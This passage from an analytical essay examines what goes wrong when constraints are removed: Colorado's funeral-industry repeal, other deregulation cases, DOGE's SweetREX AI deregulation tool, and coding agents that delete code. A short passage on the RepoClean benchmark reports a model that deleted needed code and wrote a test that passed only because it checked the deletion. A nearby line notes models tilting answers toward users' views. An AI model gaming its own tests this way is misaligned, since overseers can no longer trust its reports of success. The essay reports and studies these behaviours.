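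Two laws followed in 2024. House Bill 1335 requires inspections. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-173* (2024) requires funeral directors, embalmers, cremationists and others in the trade to hold a licence from 1 January 2027. Applicants must pass a criminal record check and disclose any action against a licence they held in another state. People already in the trade who lack the new qualifications but have 4,000 hours of experience can apply for a provisional licence.

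On 20 August 2025, inspectors first visited Davis Mortuary in Pueblo under the new law and noticed a strong smell. One of the owners, who was also the county coroner, asked them not to enter a room whose door was behind a cardboard display. The inspectors found decomposing bodies inside. According to The Colorado Sun (2025), the owner told them that some had been waiting for cremation for about 15 years and that he might have given families fake ashes. Investigators eventually recovered 24 bodies. ABC News' *Brothers are accused of mishandling remains of two dozen people* (2026) reports that police arrested the owner and his brother in June 2026 on charges that include 125 counts of abuse of a corpse.

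The discovery also left the county without a working coroner's office. *Executive Order D 2025 013* (Polis, 2025) declared a state of emergency and set aside $300,000 for the response. That sum alone equals about $1,360 for each of the 220 funeral homes on the state's register in 2021–22.

### Licences or inspections

Tabarrok disputed the idea that abuses in Colorado resulted from the state abolishing a safeguard forty years earlier. In *Colorado’s Funeral Mistake* (Marginal Revolution, June 2026), he argued that there is no evidence that abuses were worse in Colorado than elsewhere, and that similar ones are easy to find in states with strict licensing. He added that hours of training have very little to do with crimes of this kind, and that the 40-year sentence in the worst Colorado case should be incentive enough not to commit them.

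The best-known example from a state that licensed funeral directors is the Tri-State Crematory in Georgia, which prompted Colorado's 2002 review. Investigators found 334 bodies that the operator had left in sheds, in vaults and on the ground. Funeral homes had been sending bodies to the crematory for years. Georgia's rules for licensing and inspecting crematories did not cover Tri-State because it dealt only with funeral homes, not directly with the public.

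| Case | Did the state license funeral directors? | Did it routinely inspect the premises? | How long bodies were there | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tri-State, Georgia, 2002 | Yes | No | About five years | A tip |
| Montrose, Colorado, 2018 | No | No | Does not apply (sale of body parts) | An FBI investigation |
| Penrose, Colorado, 2023 | No | No | Up to four years | A smell |
| Pueblo, Colorado, 2025 | No | Not before that visit | About 15 years, by the owner's account | The first required inspection |

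Tri-State shows that licensing funeral directors does not prevent this kind of harm. The Penrose owner's history suggests the same. He held an Oklahoma licence as a funeral director in charge from 2005 to 2012, so he had once met the kind of standard that Colorado lacked. Colorado Politics found an unpaid civil judgment against his Oklahoma business but reported no disciplinary action, so even the new duty to disclose past discipline might not have stopped him.

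None of the four premises had routine inspections. In Pueblo, inspectors found the bodies more than a year before licences were due to return, which is the clearest available evidence that inspections can work without licences, but it is only one case. The table also lists only notorious failures, and a fair test would need to include funeral homes that inspectors visited regularly. Some of those have presumably had scandals too, since a determined owner can hide things from an inspector, although 190 bodies would be hard to hide.

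Tabarrok is right that nobody has shown a higher rate of abuse in Colorado. But he compares no rates, and the state findings he quotes come from a period when nobody in Colorado was collecting complaints. For the 2007 review, 15 licensing states reported 251 complaints against funeral directors and 342 disciplinary actions in a single year, including 230 fines and ten revocations. Misconduct therefore occurred under licensing, but Colorado had no comparable figures. In a state with 220 funeral homes, even a large increase in such a rare crime would be difficult to detect.

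The argument that long prison sentences will deter others is weaker. A sentence deters people who expect to be caught, and the owners in Penrose and Pueblo had gone years without being caught. The department had made the same argument in 2002, when it said that criminal convictions would deter others.

Licences could also matter by keeping out people whom other states have barred. Funeral directors made this claim in 2007, and a former director from Kansas told Denver7 that people who lost a licence elsewhere were always advised to move to Colorado. Nobody seems to have counted them. If many came, some of the harm in Colorado would otherwise have occurred in other states, so the repeal would have added less harm nationally than it did in Colorado.

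Ending the licences probably brought a modest, well-measured benefit and little demonstrable harm, but ending the inspections probably let serious abuses continue for much longer than they otherwise would have. Colorado is now restoring both. Focal News' *Colorado Funeral Workers Face Jan. 1 Licensing Deadline Under New Law* (2026) reports that about 1,100 people need a licence. The state had approved 387 full and 333 provisional licences by early December, and one legislator thought nearly a third of workers might still lack one. If the wage study is right, the new licences will make funerals more expensive again. The inspections may provide most of the protection.

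### Removals with little or no recorded harm

Alabama began licensing barbers in 1973, requiring 1,500 hours of schooling, and the number of barbers soon fell sharply. It dropped the licence in 1983 and restored it in 2013 with 1,000 hours. The new law's sponsor spoke of a duty to keep such services "safe and sanitary", but Thornton and Timmons cite no infections or injuries from the thirty years without a state licence. They also note that cosmetologists, who compete with barbers and may gain from limits on them, had supported barber licences for decades. Seven counties kept their own licences throughout, so a researcher could have compared customers' health there with customers' health in the rest of the state. Without such a comparison, the case provides no evidence that the repeal did harm and only weak evidence that it was harmless.

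Other repeals have left even less evidence of their effects. Wisconsin abolished its watchmaking board in 1979 and offered watchmakers a refund of their fees. Alabama required interior designers to hold a licence from 2001 until 2004, when a court found the law unconstitutional, though the state continued to restrict who could use the title. The absence of recorded harm is more reassuring in these cases than it was for funeral homes, because customers can see the damage. They can tell that a watch has stopped or that a room looks terrible, and will complain or go elsewhere. Bad work on a watch is also cheap to fix.

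Florida gained a larger benefit when it let its statute on trucking within the state lapse in 1980. The statute had limited which firms could carry freight and what they could charge. *Motor Carrier Deregulation* (Blair, Kaserman and McClave, 1986) estimated that rates then fell by about 15%. But safety rules lapsed too, and the state later had to restore them. The evidence for lower prices is fairly good, but it is unclear whether the gap in safety rules caused any crashes. That would be difficult to establish after so many years, since trucking was changing quickly across the country.

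Florida and Colorado both mistakenly abolished a whole statute or board when the case for repeal concerned only part of it. Florida lawmakers noticed what else they had removed and restored it, but Colorado took about forty years to restore routine inspections.

### Rifles, chemical plants and a tower block

In 1994 the US Congress passed a ten-year ban on the sale of many semi-automatic rifles and of large magazines. It expired in September 2004. An evaluation for the Justice Department, *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* (Koper, Woods and Roth, 2004), had predicted that renewal would have a small effect on American gun violence at best, perhaps too small to measure.

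*Cross-Border Spillover* (Dube, Dube and García-Ponce, 2013) examines how the expiry of the US federal assault weapons ban affected violence in Mexico. California kept its own ban, while Texas, Arizona and New Mexico had none. If the expiry made guns easier to smuggle, violence should have risen more in Mexican towns near those three states than in towns near California. The study found that total homicides, gun homicides and gun seizures all rose more near those three states. The increase was largest where drug trafficking was heavy and local elections had recently become more competitive, which the paper attributes to the breakdown of informal deals between cartels and long-established local governments.

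This is the best evidence of harm among the cases here, because it has a comparison group and several outcomes that moved together. The study also stops in 2006, before the Mexican government's military campaign against the cartels could distort the results. The main doubt is whether something else, such as smuggling routes, changed along the Texas, Arizona and New Mexico border at the same time. Because the effect depended on local politics, the same expiry might also have done much less damage in another decade. Both studies could be correct, since one examined violence in the United States and the other found deaths in Mexico, whose residents had no vote on the ban.

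There is much less evidence from chemical plants. A federal programme, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, required about 3,200 high-risk plants to follow security plans that the government had approved. The programme's legal authority expired on 28 July 2023. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to one to extend it, but a single senator's objection prevented a quick vote in the Senate before the deadline. After the expiry, inspectors could no longer enter plants without an invitation, and the government stopped checking workers against its list of suspected terrorists.

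According to the agency in charge, more than a third of inspections before the lapse had found at least one security gap. After the lapse, the agency had no way to know how many gaps there were. No attack on a plant was publicly linked to the lapse in its first year, but such attacks are so rare that a year without one is little evidence either way. The case is therefore good evidence that a useful constraint can disappear by accident, but we can learn almost nothing from it yet about the size of the harm.

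The fire at Grenfell Tower in London, which killed 72 people in June 2017, followed a delay in adding a constraint. In 2009 a fire at Lakanal House, another London tower block, had killed six people. In 2013 the coroner asked the government to review its guidance on fire safety in buildings, particularly on the spread of fire over outside walls. The government had not finished the review when Grenfell burned. During those years ministers required departments to remove burdens on business before adding new ones, at first one for one and later at higher ratios.

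The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) concluded that the deregulation agenda dominated the housing department's thinking so much that even matters affecting the safety of life "were ignored, delayed or disregarded". The minister who had led the department until 2015 told the inquiry that the policy did not apply to building regulations, but the inquiry found that his officials and documents from the time contradicted him. If he sincerely believed that building regulations were exempt, then a quota on new regulations can discourage safeguards even where it does not formally apply, because officials expect resistance and stop asking for them.

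There is strong evidence that the pressure to cut rules caused delay, because the inquiry had access to internal documents and questioned witnesses under oath. The link from the delay to the deaths is less certain. The inquiry also blamed the firms that carried out the refurbishment and manufacturers that had misled buyers about how their products behaved in a fire. It had found earlier that the tower's outer walls already failed to comply with the building regulations. Clearer guidance might have led the designers to choose a different material, but they might also have misread or ignored it.

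### Patterns in the harm

*Delay.* The Colorado reviews took place seven, 19 and 24 years after the repeal, and the Montrose raid came after 35. A review after five or ten years, which is more follow-up than most repeals get, would have found lower prices and no pattern of abuse. Both the harm and its discovery were delayed. By the owner's account, the bodies in Pueblo began to accumulate in about 2010, 27 years after the repeal, and they were discovered 15 years later. Harm isn't always this slow to appear, since homicides near the Mexican border rose within about two years of the ban's expiry. The delay seems to be longest where the constraint guards against a rare event or against a few bad actors who can conceal what they do. Benefits tend to arrive sooner, because firms change their prices within months.

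Reviewers had rarely consulted the people who were later harmed. In 2002 the Colorado department spoke to practitioners, their associations, a college, several public bodies and one consumer group. It could not consult families who did not know that their relatives' ashes were fake. The evaluation of the weapons ban covered only the United States, as its sponsors had asked. Including everyone whom a repeal might affect would help in some cases, but somebody must first suspect that those people are affected.

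Some of the harm was in things nobody measured. Economists measured wages in Colorado and freight rates in Florida because data on them existed, but nobody kept comparable data on the treatment of bodies. Often the constraint had been the source of the data. A licensing board receives complaints and an inspector writes reports, so ending them removes both the protection and the record of whether people needed it. The repeal then looks better the longer it lasts. Repeal does not explain all of the missing data, since Colorado's board kept poor records even while it existed. Still, reported problems can fall after a constraint is removed because the removal ended the reporting, so a reviewer should not count the fall as a success without evidence from an independent source.

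Follow-up was weak in both Alabama and Colorado. Alabama could have compared counties that kept barber licences with counties that didn't, but no sign has emerged that anyone did. Colorado let the number of people certified under its substitute for licensing fall from about 200 to 43 without reconsidering the decision that depended on that substitute. Franz and Woods (2026), in *Colorado restores access to funeral home inspection reports*, report that even the state's 2024 repair bill, meant to restore trust in the industry, quietly ended the public's right to see inspection reports. Their station discovered this in 2025, and the state restored access in 2026.

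These patterns come from a small number of cases, several of which are well known only because they went badly. These cases can't show how often removing a constraint causes harm, and it may be rare.

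## AI tools given rules, contracts and grants to cut

People made all the removals described so far, usually at the pace of a legislature. In the summer of 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office that Elon Musk had led earlier that year, presented a much faster method to staff at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). Its slides advertised an "AI solution for regulation extermination" called SweetREX. Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA* reports that a third-year economics undergraduate created the tool and that it ran mainly on Google's Gemini model.

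The slides and a guide for reviewers are public because Democracy Forward, a legal group critical of the administration, requested them under freedom-of-information law, according to FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*. The documents describe in some detail how an AI system designed to delete rules would choose among real ones.

### How SweetREX chose rules

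DOGE's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* sets out five steps:

1. The tool analyses every regulation, section by section, and recommends keeping it, deleting it or deleting part of it. Staff who run the relevant programme review each recommendation, which produces a first "delete plan".
2. The tool marks the deletions in Word documents. Staff settle the plan and recommend either an ordinary proposal, which invites public comment first, or a direct final rule.
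3. The tool drafts the legal documents. Attorneys rewrite them and send them to the White House office that reviews regulations.
4. After the public has commented, the tool groups similar comments and drafts responses. Staff and attorneys use these to prepare the final rule.
5. The tool checks the department's earlier notifications and drafts updates for staff and attorneys to approve.

The first step matters most because the later steps use the list it produces. DOGE gave the tool nine criteria for that step, derived from a 2024 Supreme Court decision on agencies' powers and a 2025 executive order, along with the statutes that authorize each section and the larger part of the code around it. The slide on inputs does not list the agency's published explanation of the rule, the comments it received, or any data on accidents, complaints or enforcement. The right-hand column below compares each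 criterion with those inputs.

| Reason to delete a rule | Could the rule and its statutes settle it? |
|---|---|
| 1. It lacks a clear basis in the best reading of its statute | Largely |
| 2. It raises serious constitutional concerns or may exceed federal power | In part |
| 3. It rests on an unlawful delegation of power by Congress | In part |
| 4. It addresses a major issue without clear authorization | In part |
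| 5. Its costs to private parties appear to outweigh its public benefits | No |
| 6. It unjustifiably impedes innovation, economic development or similar interests | No |
| 7. It places undue burdens on small or private businesses | No |
| 8. It only restates the statute | Yes |
| 9. It classifies people by race or treats them differently because of it | Yes |

Only the fifth criterion covers protective value, and none of the listed inputs contains evidence about it. The model would have had to rely on whatever it learned about the hazard in training. Of the five kinds of knowledge about the depot's unloading rule, SweetREX had the first two, the rule's wording and its legal authority.

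The first column staff had to check was headed "Statutorily Required". If the tool's answer was no, it recommended deleting the whole section. Whether a statute requires a rule is a reasonable legal question, but the answer is a poor guide to how much protection the rule provides, because Congress often gives an agency an aim and leaves it to write the rules. A statute may therefore authorize a rule without requiring it. At the depot, the fire code lets the marshal set unloading hours but does not oblige him to set any. Even a tool that interpreted the code correctly would mark the unloading rule for deletion, and without that rule the daily alarm test would no longer have a quiet hour.

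Staff could keep a section that no statute required if they thought it necessary for another reason, but the guide made this more work than deleting it. DOGE told them to treat the proposed eliminations as the default. To keep a section that the tool had flagged for deletion, staff were to write three or four sentences, ideally on why it was essential to the agency's core mission, its legal obligations or the integrity of its programmes. Deleting a section that the tool had proposed keeping required about one sentence, and agreeing with a deletion required no explanation. Staff then went through the remaining sections again, looking for parts to delete.

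Writing three sentences to keep one rule is not much work, but if the tool flagged 500 sections, employees would have to write at least 1,500 sentences to keep them all and make only 500 menu selections to cut them all. The difference matters most when an employee suspects that a rule does something useful but does not know what, because the employee would have to do some research before writing the three sentences.

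Under the guide, staff were also to consider a substantive rewrite only if they could not delete all or part of the section. Trying deletion first can remove a rule that is worth fixing. For example, the safety agency thought that replacing the unworkable validation step in the federal standard for factory presses would improve both safety and productivity, but the standard looked easy to delete because no company used the systems it covered.

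SweetREX reported its results by word count. By that measure, deleting a detailed safety standard with exact dimensions and test procedures achieves more than deleting a one-line prohibition. Word count was one of 13 features on DOGE's list, none of which estimated the harm a deletion might cause. The slides promised a "basic" analysis of economic impact, with a more complex one to follow in about a month. If that analysis had included lost benefits, it would have provided part of the missing estimate.

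How the model weighed the nine criteria is unknown. One slide refers to more than 8,000 words of prompts, but HUD withheld most of this material. Freedom of the Press Foundation reports that the department treated prompts and "deliberative AI input" as legally privileged, without apparent precedent. One person familiar with the records told FedScoop that a model prompted by people who want deregulation will tend to recommend it. That is plausible, since language models often shift their answers toward their users' views, but nobody can check whether this happened with SweetREX without the prompts.

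### Who made the decisions, and how fast

DOGE's slides repeat several times that the agency's policy and legal teams would make all the decisions. Staff could overrule any recommendation or exclude a section from the process. Under the guide, staff were to choose an ordinary proposal with public comment for any deletion that might be controversial or have a large impact. Attorneys had to approve each decision, and the White House would review the result. SweetREX could only recommend and draft, whereas some coding agents can delete files directly.

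DOGE also listed "cross-cut regulation implications" among the features, so the tool was supposed to account for how a deletion affects other regulations, but the documents do not explain how it would do this. The guide's examples concern wording. If staff delete a section that defines the role of a "Director", for instance, they may need to replace the word in a neighbouring section. A language model should be good at finding such leftover references. But the unloading rule and the alarm test do not refer to each other, and a spreadsheet with one row per section does little to help a reviewer connect them.

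This division of labour could work well if staff had enough time, because the tool's information about the statutes and an employee's knowledge of what happens at the depot would together cover most of what is relevant. But Ascher and Lewis write in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that DOGE's plan allowed a person 12 minutes to review each deregulatory proposal. At that rate, someone could review 1,000 proposals in 200 hours. Baugus and Bose estimate that a single state sunset review takes from several hundred to several thousand hours.

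In its slides, DOGE promised to cut the hours spent on each section by 93%. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that the starting figures were "wildly incorrect", because reviewing comments often took weeks even for rules the department was trying to issue quickly. If those figures were too low, the tool might save even more hours, but it would also be replacing more human thought.

Comments deserve special care in a deletion programme, because they are one of the few ways an agency can learn about a use it never intended. Ascher and Lewis put the planned human review at a hundredth of a second per comment, with SweetREX grouping the comments by argument for staff to choose from. Grouping suits a mass campaign in which thousands of people make the same point, but it suits the depot less well, because the only comment about the alarm test might come from one technician. A single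 comment was enough to remove the expiry date from one of the energy commission's 53 regulations.

Courts provide another check. In its 1983 *State Farm* decision, on the repeal of a car-safety requirement, the Supreme Court held that an agency acts unlawfully if it ignores an important aspect of the problem or gives an explanation that contradicts its evidence. Ascher and Lewis argue that an agency that merely approves a model's output risks breaking this rule, and that it would also have to explain how it chose, prompted and tested the model. Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a trade union body, said in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* that relying too heavily on AI could lead to more scrutiny by judges instead of more repeals.

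This is probably the strongest existing protection against a badly reasoned deletion, since it requires an agency to consider protective value whatever its target, but it depends on somebody suing. People who do not know that a rule protects them are unlikely to sue, and withheld prompts make it harder to show how the agency reached its decision.

### The target and the known results

In *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, Thubron summarizes documents obtained by the Washington Post that describe the plan behind the tool. DOGE proposed to analyse about 200,000 federal regulations and delete 100,000 of them by the first anniversary of President Trump's inauguration, in January 2026. By 1 September 2025, agencies were to finish their own lists of regulations to delete. DOGE would then combine these into a list of half of all federal regulations, a total it had set before the agencies submitted their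 lists.

DOGE estimated that complying with federal rules costs $3.1 trillion a year and that cutting half of the rules would save $1.5 trillion, about half of that cost. This assumes that the deleted rules cost about as much to comply with as the average rule. The savings would equal the net benefit only if the deleted rules prevented no harm.

The tool had made decisions on 1,083 sections of HUD's regulations in under two weeks, according to the same documents. A HUD employee said that it made several errors, including claims that the people who wrote the regulations had misunderstood the law when the tool had misread it. These are misreadings in the sense used earlier, and a better model would presumably make fewer. The employee could detect them because anyone can compare a regulation with its statute. An error about what a rule prevents would have been much harder to spot, because the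 spreadsheet contained no evidence about that.

By late 2026, no public record connected SweetREX to the repeal of any particular HUD rule. According to FedScoop's source, neither the released documents nor the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules, showed whether HUD had repealed anything based on the tool's recommendations. HUD did not answer questions about SweetREX and left it out of its inventory of AI uses. DOGE also said in its presentation that the tool had written "100% of deregulations" at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, but Thubron's account lists none that took effect.

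Officials seem to have continued developing the idea. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, describes SweetREX as still in development in August 2025, when the White House budget office discussed it on a video call. Democracy Forward reports that the budget office has since rolled out a SweetREX "plan builder" for agencies. The clearest confirmed case of AI helping to remove constraints is at the Department of Veterans Affairs. Democracy Forward's *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions* says that records from the department confirm that it used AI to repeal guidance documents. The Treasury has also reported a tool that identifies regulations to rescind.

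Actual repeals fall far short of the target of 100,000 rules. *Regulatory Reform Results for Fiscal Year 2025*, from OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations, shows that only 218 of that year's 646 deregulatory actions deleted, modified or refined the Code of Federal Regulations. One action can remove many rules, but the 218 would have had to delete about 460 each to reach the target. The Treasury took 118 of the 646 actions, and none of these was a rulemaking, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. Most were notices and declarations that old tax rulings were obsolete, and many of those rulings concerned provisions that Congress had repealed years or decades earlier.

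Ascher and Lewis noted that the expected wave of repeals had "yet to materialize". The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Mid-year 2026* (2026) counted 1,454 final rules of every kind in the first half of 2026, many of them meant to deregulate. A Bloomberg Law review that March found that the administration had erased only a handful of major rules. Experts with differing views on regulation told Government Executive that the administration had overstated its cuts but had changed the process in ways that prepare for more cuts.

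HUD removed some constraints during this period, but nothing published links the removals to AI. It ended a final approval step in the environmental review of HUD-supported housing projects with more than 200 units or a mortgage above $5 million, according to The Real Deal's *HUD trims environmental review for federally-backed multifamily projects* (2026). It also withdrew eight fair housing guidance documents. According to Orrick's *HUD withdraws eight fair housing guidance documents as part of deregulatory review* (2026), the department kept a document only if it was prescribed by statute, interpreted the law correctly and reduced the burden of compliance.

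If HUD applied the third condition literally, it would withdraw any guidance that left the burden unchanged, however much harm it prevented. Criteria that people apply can therefore omit protective value too. SweetREX's designers started from much the same legal and economic criteria as the department's officials, and the tool would have applied them faster.

### Veterans' contracts and humanities grants

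Two other DOGE projects used AI to cut spending. They are not direct evidence about removing rules, because cancelling a contract does not permit something that was forbidden, as deleting a rule does. Reviewers face a similar difficulty, however, because they can find the price in a contract but usually much less about what would happen without it.

At the Department of Veterans Affairs, a DOGE tool looked for contracts the department could do without. It read only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 1,600 words, and flagged more than 2,000 contracts. ProPublica, a non-profit news organization, found that the tool wrongly valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. The department said it had ended nearly 600 contracts in all but gave few details. ProPublica identified at least two dozen of those on the tool's list.

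The tool was sometimes wrong about a contract's price by a factor of almost a thousand, although price should be easy to assess. Anyone who ranked contracts by these figures would have put the worst errors near the top, as the optimizer's curse predicts. The tool also received only the first few pages of a contract, so however well it reasoned, it could not take into account a description of the work or its importance that might come later.

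In the second project, DOGE staff asked ChatGPT whether each grant from the National Endowment for the Humanities fell under diversity, equity and inclusion, which the administration wanted to stop funding. They told it to answer in fewer than 120 characters, or about twenty words. In May 2026 a federal court ruled that the grant cancellations were unlawful.

The main weakness in this case was that the prompt was for sorting grants into categories, so even a perfectly accurate answer would not show what a project was worth. Jonathan Walter, of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, told Government Executive that officials could use a similar prompt to discard public comments they dislike, such as those that mention race. In a programme to delete rules, discarding comments would be worse than a wrong answer about one grant, because it would remove some of the evidence about what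 the rules do.

FedScoop's *HUD eyes AI tool to review grant spending. Housing advocates have concerns* (2026) reports that HUD planned to start using an AI tool at the end of September 2026 to analyse every check written by grant recipients. Housing and technology experts worried about political misuse and the effect on small organizations. Whether the tool leads to cuts depends on what officials do with the payments it flags.

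The tools for contracts and grants, and SweetREX as presented in 2025, ran on models that are now old, so their mistakes are weak evidence about what a model would do in late 2026. A current model can read a long contract in full and is unlikely to regularly confuse $35,000 with $34 million. But a newer model would not by itself change SweetREX's inputs, the question asked about the humanities grants, the default of deleting or the target of cutting half.

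The experiments described earlier, on rules' purposes and on code, come closest to testing newer models on this kind of work, but none asked a model to choose which regulations to delete.

A more direct test would be fairly easy to design. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) suggests that agencies have models summarize the comments on past rules and compare the summaries with the agency's own analysis. Researchers could adapt this to repeals whose consequences are known. For example, they might give a model Colorado's funeral law and the evidence available in 1983, and see whether it would drop the licences but keep the inspections. Since a current model was probably trained on reports of the bodies at Penrose, they would also need more obscure cases, including repeals that proved harmless.

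### Whether past harm rates carry over

Past removals of rules are a poor guide to the harm from cutting half of them, because earlier reviewers could stop when they ran out of easy candidates. Even if one past removal in twenty went badly, that rate might not hold for the next 100,000. The cases of harm described earlier can't establish such a rate anyway, so they don't support the argument that large cuts would do little harm because governments have removed rules for decades with modest documented harm.

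Suppose a rulebook has 1,000 rules, of which 50 are obsolete and the other 950 each prevent some harm. The table shows how many of those 950 a reviewer deletes under different deletion targets.

| Rules to delete | Working rules deleted by someone who spots every obsolete rule | Working rules deleted by someone who chooses at random, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 19 |
| 50 | 0 | 47.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 95 |
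| 500 | 450 | 475 |

An ordinary review might delete 20 rules, of which 19 are obsolete and one is a mistake. Deleting 500 rules would remove at least 450 working ones, because only 50 are obsolete. The review's 5% error rate would predict just 25. The table also shows that the ability to recognize obsolete rules matters a great deal in a small cut but makes little difference in a large one. With a target of 500, perfect recognition saves only 25 working rules compared with choosing at random.

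A working rule may still deserve deletion if its burden exceeds its protective value. Suppose 250 of the 950 working rules do. A perfect reviewer with a target of 500 deletions would then make 300 good ones and 200 bad ones. In general, if the target is q and only w rules deserve deletion, at least q − w deletions will be mistakes. A target of half the rules can avoid mistakes only if at least half deserve deletion.

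We can't infer w from past removal rates, because lobbying and missing data kept some rules in place regardless of their worth. The best argument for expecting an AI tool to do better than earlier reviews is that, if lobbyists could not pressure it, it might find many bad rules that people left in place. But the highest tally from the state reviews was Ohio's 29%, well short of half. Texas did cut its number of alcohol permit types by more than half, so a large cut can be reasonable in a field where many rules do the same job. Applying that proportion to every federal regulation would require showing that the rest of the rulebook has as much overlap.

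The number of bad deletions is also a poor measure of the harm they do. A reviewer who knew how much protection each rule provided could delete the 450 working rules that matter least, and the total harm might be small. SweetREX could not have done this with its listed inputs, because they contained almost no information about whether deleting a rule would cause a minor problem or a disaster.

Small cuts are also a poor guide to large ones because some rules back each other up. Suppose that the 1,000 rules include 30 pairs of such safeguards, like the depot's worker and alarm, and that losing either one of a pair is harmless. If a reviewer deletes 20 rules at random, the chance of losing both members of a given pair is about 1 in 2,600, and the expected number of lost pairs is 0.01. If the reviewer deletes 500, the chance is about one in four, and the expected number is 7.5. Deleting 25 times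 as many rules removes about 650 times as many pairs, so decades of small, harmless repeals would give very little warning of what a large cut would do. A careful reviewer would do better than chance, but only by knowing which rules form pairs.

The most serious objection is that better models could read the whole record. A reviewer with 12 minutes per rule cannot read the original explanation, thousands of comments, later court cases and years of accident reports, but a current model could read much of this material for every rule. Since 1946, federal agencies have had to publish a statement of purpose with most new regulations, so the reason given at adoption is often easy to find. SweetREX's designers could have included it with little effort, which would probably have prevented some misreadings.

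The record would still be incomplete, because a model cannot read data that agencies never collected. But the model might report that the evidence is missing, which would be more useful than a confident yes or no. Ascher recommends that agencies ask models for objections and uncertainties before asking for a conclusion. He also recommends asking the same question more than once, since differences between the answers can reveal uncertainty.

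People would also have to check the results. Ascher argues that an agency should use no more of a model's work than its staff can review, and none that takes as long to verify as to produce. Checking a summary of one rule's purpose is manageable, because the model can point to the passages it relied on. Checking that no other rule depends on the one up for deletion is much harder. If a proper check took one working day per rule, checking 100,000 deletions would take about 400 person-years.

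Better reading also does not change the target. In the rulebook where 300 rules deserve deletion, a model that understood everything would find those 300 and then have to choose another 200 to meet the target. It would choose the least harmful ones, which is an improvement over SweetREX, but its owner would be better off if it could stop at 300. The benefit of a more capable reviewer therefore depends on whether the person who sets the target will accept a smaller number.

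## Coding agents that delete code, tests and data

Software is the best place to measure what an AI system breaks when it removes constraints, because researchers can run a program with and without one of its sections. They can't do this with a housing regulation, so nobody knows how many useful sections SweetREX would have removed.

Suppose software controls the depot's pumps. A test blocks the release of any new version that fails to stop the pump at 90,000 litres. An input check rejects gauge readings below zero. A permission lets the control room, but not office computers, open the valves. A branch, which is code that runs only under a certain condition, closes every valve if both gauges fail at once. Developers have to maintain all four and wait for the test to finish. The branch may go years without running, so a reviewer who looked only at ordinary logs could easily think it was unnecessary.

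### Dead code at Meta

Since about 2018 Meta, which owns Facebook, has used an automatic system called SCARF to delete code and data that nothing uses any more. Meta's *Automating dead code cleanup* (2023) describes the procedure for code:

1. SCARF builds a graph of which pieces of code refer to which others, using information from the compilers.
2. It adds links that the compilers miss. Server logs, for example, show which web addresses still receive requests.
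3. It looks for pieces that no live code can reach. As a precaution, it also searches the text of Meta's code for their names.
4. It proposes a change that deletes these pieces and explains why they appear to be dead. An engineer reviews the proposal, except in some languages where Meta trusts the analysis enough to skip the review.

An earlier version of SCARF examined each piece of code separately and deleted those that nothing referred to, so two obsolete pieces that referred to each other would both survive, much like the alarm and the duty to answer it. Examining the whole graph of references instead increased the dead code removed from one of Meta's largest codebases by nearly 50%. SCARF is also unlikely to delete two safeguards that back each other up, because it leaves alone anything still in use.

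Deleted data is harder to restore than deleted code, so SCARF removes data in stages. According to Meta's *Automating data removal* (2023), it first checks whether any code mentions a type of data or any program has been reading it. If it finds neither, it notifies the responsible team and waits for objections. It then blocks access, so that a program that still needs the data gets an error before the data is gone. It deletes the data only after a further wait, and many of Meta's systems keep backups in case of a mistake. The team doesn't have to reply, so silence leads to deletion, as it did for the energy commission's 53 regulations, but only after two separate checks have found no sign of use.

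SCARF deleted more than 100 million lines of code in five years, through over 370,000 proposed changes. (*Dead Code Removal at Meta* (2023) reports 104 million lines in a single year, but Meta's blog posts give about the same total for five years.) SCARF also removed 12.8 million types of data in one year. A similar project at Google has deleted nearly 5% of the company's C++ code, according to Norman (2023). Meta acknowledges that some wrong deletions have reached its live products because the analysis missed a way the code was being used. Meta gives no error rate, so these totals do not show how much harm the deletions did.

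The method is probably weakest for things that people rarely use. If only an annual report reads a type of data, and the system monitors reads for 90 days, it will record none about three times out of four. SCARF would still keep the data as long as it could find the report's code. But if a web address receives no requests, SCARF can treat the code behind it as dead even though other code still lists it. A page for reporting emergencies could therefore look abandoned if nobody had needed it recently.

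### Cleanup by language models

Language models can attempt the same kind of work by reading the code. In *RepoClean*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took code that the developers of 34 Python projects had deleted, put it back into current versions, and asked seven models to clean it up. The 200 tasks averaged 257 obsolete lines across 16 files. The old code had broken some of each project's tests, and a model succeeded if every test passed afterwards. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on 23% of the tasks, and the worst, a small Qwen model, on 1%.

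In most failures, the agent left much of the obsolete code in place. But in 115 of the 1,400 runs (about 8%), it broke something that had worked before. In one of these, Kimi K3 deleted a method that the program still needed. The model had written its own test, which passed because it checked only that the method was gone. This is a small example of the failure one would expect from a deletion objective.

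Models do not generally seem to delete too much. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (2026) found that they tend to leave in code that a change was supposed to remove. However, when GPT-5.6 Sol was told exactly what to delete, it still failed 19.5% of the time, now mostly by deleting too much or adding code. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 18,375 changes that agents had helped to write in real projects with 95,759 by people. The odds that a change deleted a test were 0.51 to 0.77 times as high when an agent was involved. All of these changes had been accepted, so reviewers may already have rejected the worst deletions.

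Deleting a test can also be correct. DoorDash, a delivery company, uses agents to remove old feature flags, which are switches that turn part of a program on or off. The agents also delete tests for the setting that no longer exists, according to *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026). Each agent works in its own copy of the code, and tests must cover at least 95% of the lines it changes.

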